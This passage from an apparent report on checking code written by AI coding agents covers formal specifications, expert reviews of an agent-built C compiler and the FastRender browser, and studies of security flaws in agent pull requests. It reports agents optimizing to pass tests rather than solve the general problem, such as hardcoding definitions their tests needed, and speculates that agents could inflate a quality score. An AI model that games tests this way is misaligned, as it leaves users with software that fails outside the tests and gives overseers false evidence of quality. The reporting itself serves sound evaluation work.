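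A machine-checked proof can cover every possible list. A person or an agent states a property in a formal language, and a proof checker confirms each logical step in the argument that the function has that property. Choosing the property is difficult. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies "The output is in date order", so the statement must also require that the output contain exactly the same invoices as the input. Even then, the proof does not cover speed unless someone states a requirement for it, and it assumes that the compiler and the rest of the system work correctly.

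Suppose the customer wanted the invoices sorted by due date, but everybody took "date" to mean the date of issue. The function is wrong even though the tests pass, the new program agrees with the old one and the proof is valid. Stronger verifiers catch more errors in the code, but none of them can detect a mistake in what people asked for.

Zietsman proposes writing executable specifications first, then running automatic checks, and using AI review only for what the checks can't cover, such as structure and architecture. *The End of Code Review* similarly expects developers to spend more time stating requirements. Both proposals move human judgment to the specification, where the same effort may cover more code. A person can read the rule "every public function keeps its name" in seconds, while checking a large diff for it might take half an hour. But someone has to think of the rule, and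 developers sometimes discover what they want only after seeing a first version.

### Outside reviews of the compiler and the browser

Anthropic's C compiler and Cursor's browser show what agent teams produce when they have plenty of automatic feedback. Carlini's 16 agents had extensive test suites and GCC for comparison. Cursor's agents had the published web standards and could compare screenshots of their pages with correct ones.

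Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler project, read the agent-built compiler's source code and history. In *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), he calls it a "competent textbook implementation", like the early work of a strong team of undergraduates. He was impressed that the agents kept the design coherent across a large system, and he praised the documentation, but he found nothing new in the compiler.

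Lattner concludes from the compiler's mistakes that the agents worked toward passing tests rather than general solutions, and that the compiler won't cope well with programs far from its test suite. Compilers normally optimize a program while it is in an intermediate form designed for analysis, but this one turns it into assembly text and then has to read that text again to optimize it. The parser recovers poorly from errors in the user's code. The compiler also appears not to read the system's header files, which describe the functions that an operating system provides. Lattner says the agents instead wrote in the definitions that their tests needed. A program that needs other definitions may fail to compile.

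*Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (Shape of Code, 2026), written by a developer of several industrial compilers after a few hours with the code, also describes it as surprisingly well organized. The compiler handled rare features of C but often failed to reject invalid programs. For example, it accepted arithmetic on whole data structures and two variables with the same name in the same scope. Shape of Code suggests that the model learned mostly from code that compiles, which contains no such errors. Building Linux or PostgreSQL wouldn't expose the problem either, because their code is valid. GCC rejects invalid programs, so it could have served as a reference here too if someone had thought to include them in the comparison.

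The blog describes another fault that ordinary tests would miss. The compiler contains code for an optimization that avoids calculating the same thing twice, but in a few trials the optimization never took effect. The compiled programs still gave the right answers, but more slowly, so a test that checked only the answers would pass.

When Lin announced the browser, its automatic build checks were failing and it had no build instructions. emsh.cat's *Cursor implied success without evidence* reported that the code didn't compile and that Cursor hadn't identified any version that did. Lin added instructions within days, and the programmer Simon Willison then built and ran the browser. Pages were readable and mostly looked right, but they had obvious faults, such as a huge plus sign near Google's search button.

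In the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin explained that JavaScript, which most modern websites rely on, didn't work in the browser because an agent had switched it off while others were still building support for it. People could stop the agents during a run but couldn't steer them. Lin also stressed that the browser was a way to study agent teams and that Cursor never meant people to use it.

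Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) measured how hard the code would be to work on. FastRender scored 2.1 out of 5 for architecture and 1.3 for maintainability, which puts it among the worst 5% of systems the company sees. The company estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a four-star codebase. It sells the analysis tool it used, so it has an interest in finding problems. Still, the scores show that software can measure some aspects of structure automatically. Cursor could have shown its agents such scores during the run, although the agents might then have learned to raise the score without making the code easier to change.

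A measure of structure wouldn't have caught a fault that gterzian, a browser-engine developer, described in an online discussion. Web standards specify when a browser must redraw the page relative to its other work. The agents had those standards in the project, but they explained the rule incorrectly in their notes and built the browser's main loop to match. A reviewing agent that trusted the notes would have approved the code. gterzian wants a person who knows the standards to set the architecture and review each part at intervals.

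### Security weaknesses in everyday agent code

The compiler and the browser were unusual projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined more ordinary work, with 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents and 4,027 by people, from December 2024 to July 2025. A program searched the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code in 8,933 of these pull requests for patterns associated with eight classes of security weakness.

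It found at least one such pattern in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. When Kraishan pooled all five products, no class was significantly more common in the agents' code, and two were rarer: passwords or access keys written directly into the code (0.9% of pull requests compared with 2.2%) and commands that run text as code (0.2% compared with 0.8%).

*SWE-chat* found that vibe-coded work had about four times as many possible vulnerabilities per line as work where people wrote all the committed code. This appears to contradict the previous result, but the two studies measured different things, so both results can be right.

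Kraishan's study and *SWE-chat* covered different agents. Codex wrote 59% of the ag
 pull requests that Kraishan scanned and Claude Code wrote only 3%, whereas Claude Code accounts for most of *SWE-chat*. In Kraishan's data, 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests contained a suspicious pattern, about twice the human rate. This difference is in the same direction as in *SWE-chat*, but it is based on only 241 pull requests.

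Pull request size explains some of that figure. Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, and a longer change has more chances to contain a suspicious line. Per line, Claude Code's rate was only negligibly higher than the human rate. *SWE-chat* also counts findings per line, so size alone can't explain its result.

The studies also searched for different patterns. A third of *SWE-chat*'s findings concerned the files that control a project's automated workflows, which Kraishan didn't scan. Kraishan's simple text patterns would miss weaknesses that depend on how several lines work together. Kraishan also studied only projects with more than 100 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity, while *SWE-chat* had no such requirement. People who contribute to popular projects may give agents smaller and clearer tasks, or clean up the code before they submit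 it.

Kraishan found larger differences after merging. Within 90 days, 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests had a later commit that appeared to undo work in the same file, compared with 11.5% for people and 14.5% for the agent Devin. The other three agents were close to the human rate. Some of those commits may have undone somebody else's change, and developers may give different products different kinds of work. But such a wide gap between two products suggests that an average for "AI code" is a poor guide to how closely a team should check its own agent.

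This evidence doesn't settle whether agent teams write worse code than single agents. Kraishan's data end six months before Claude Code had agent teams, and each pull request is labeled with one product. *SWE-chat* mostly records a person working with one main agent, although in 48% of the Claude Code sessions that agent gave at least one task to a subagent. Teams built the compiler and the browser, but nobody rebuilt either with a single agent, so their flaws could just as easily come from the models, the instructions or the tests as from dividing the work.
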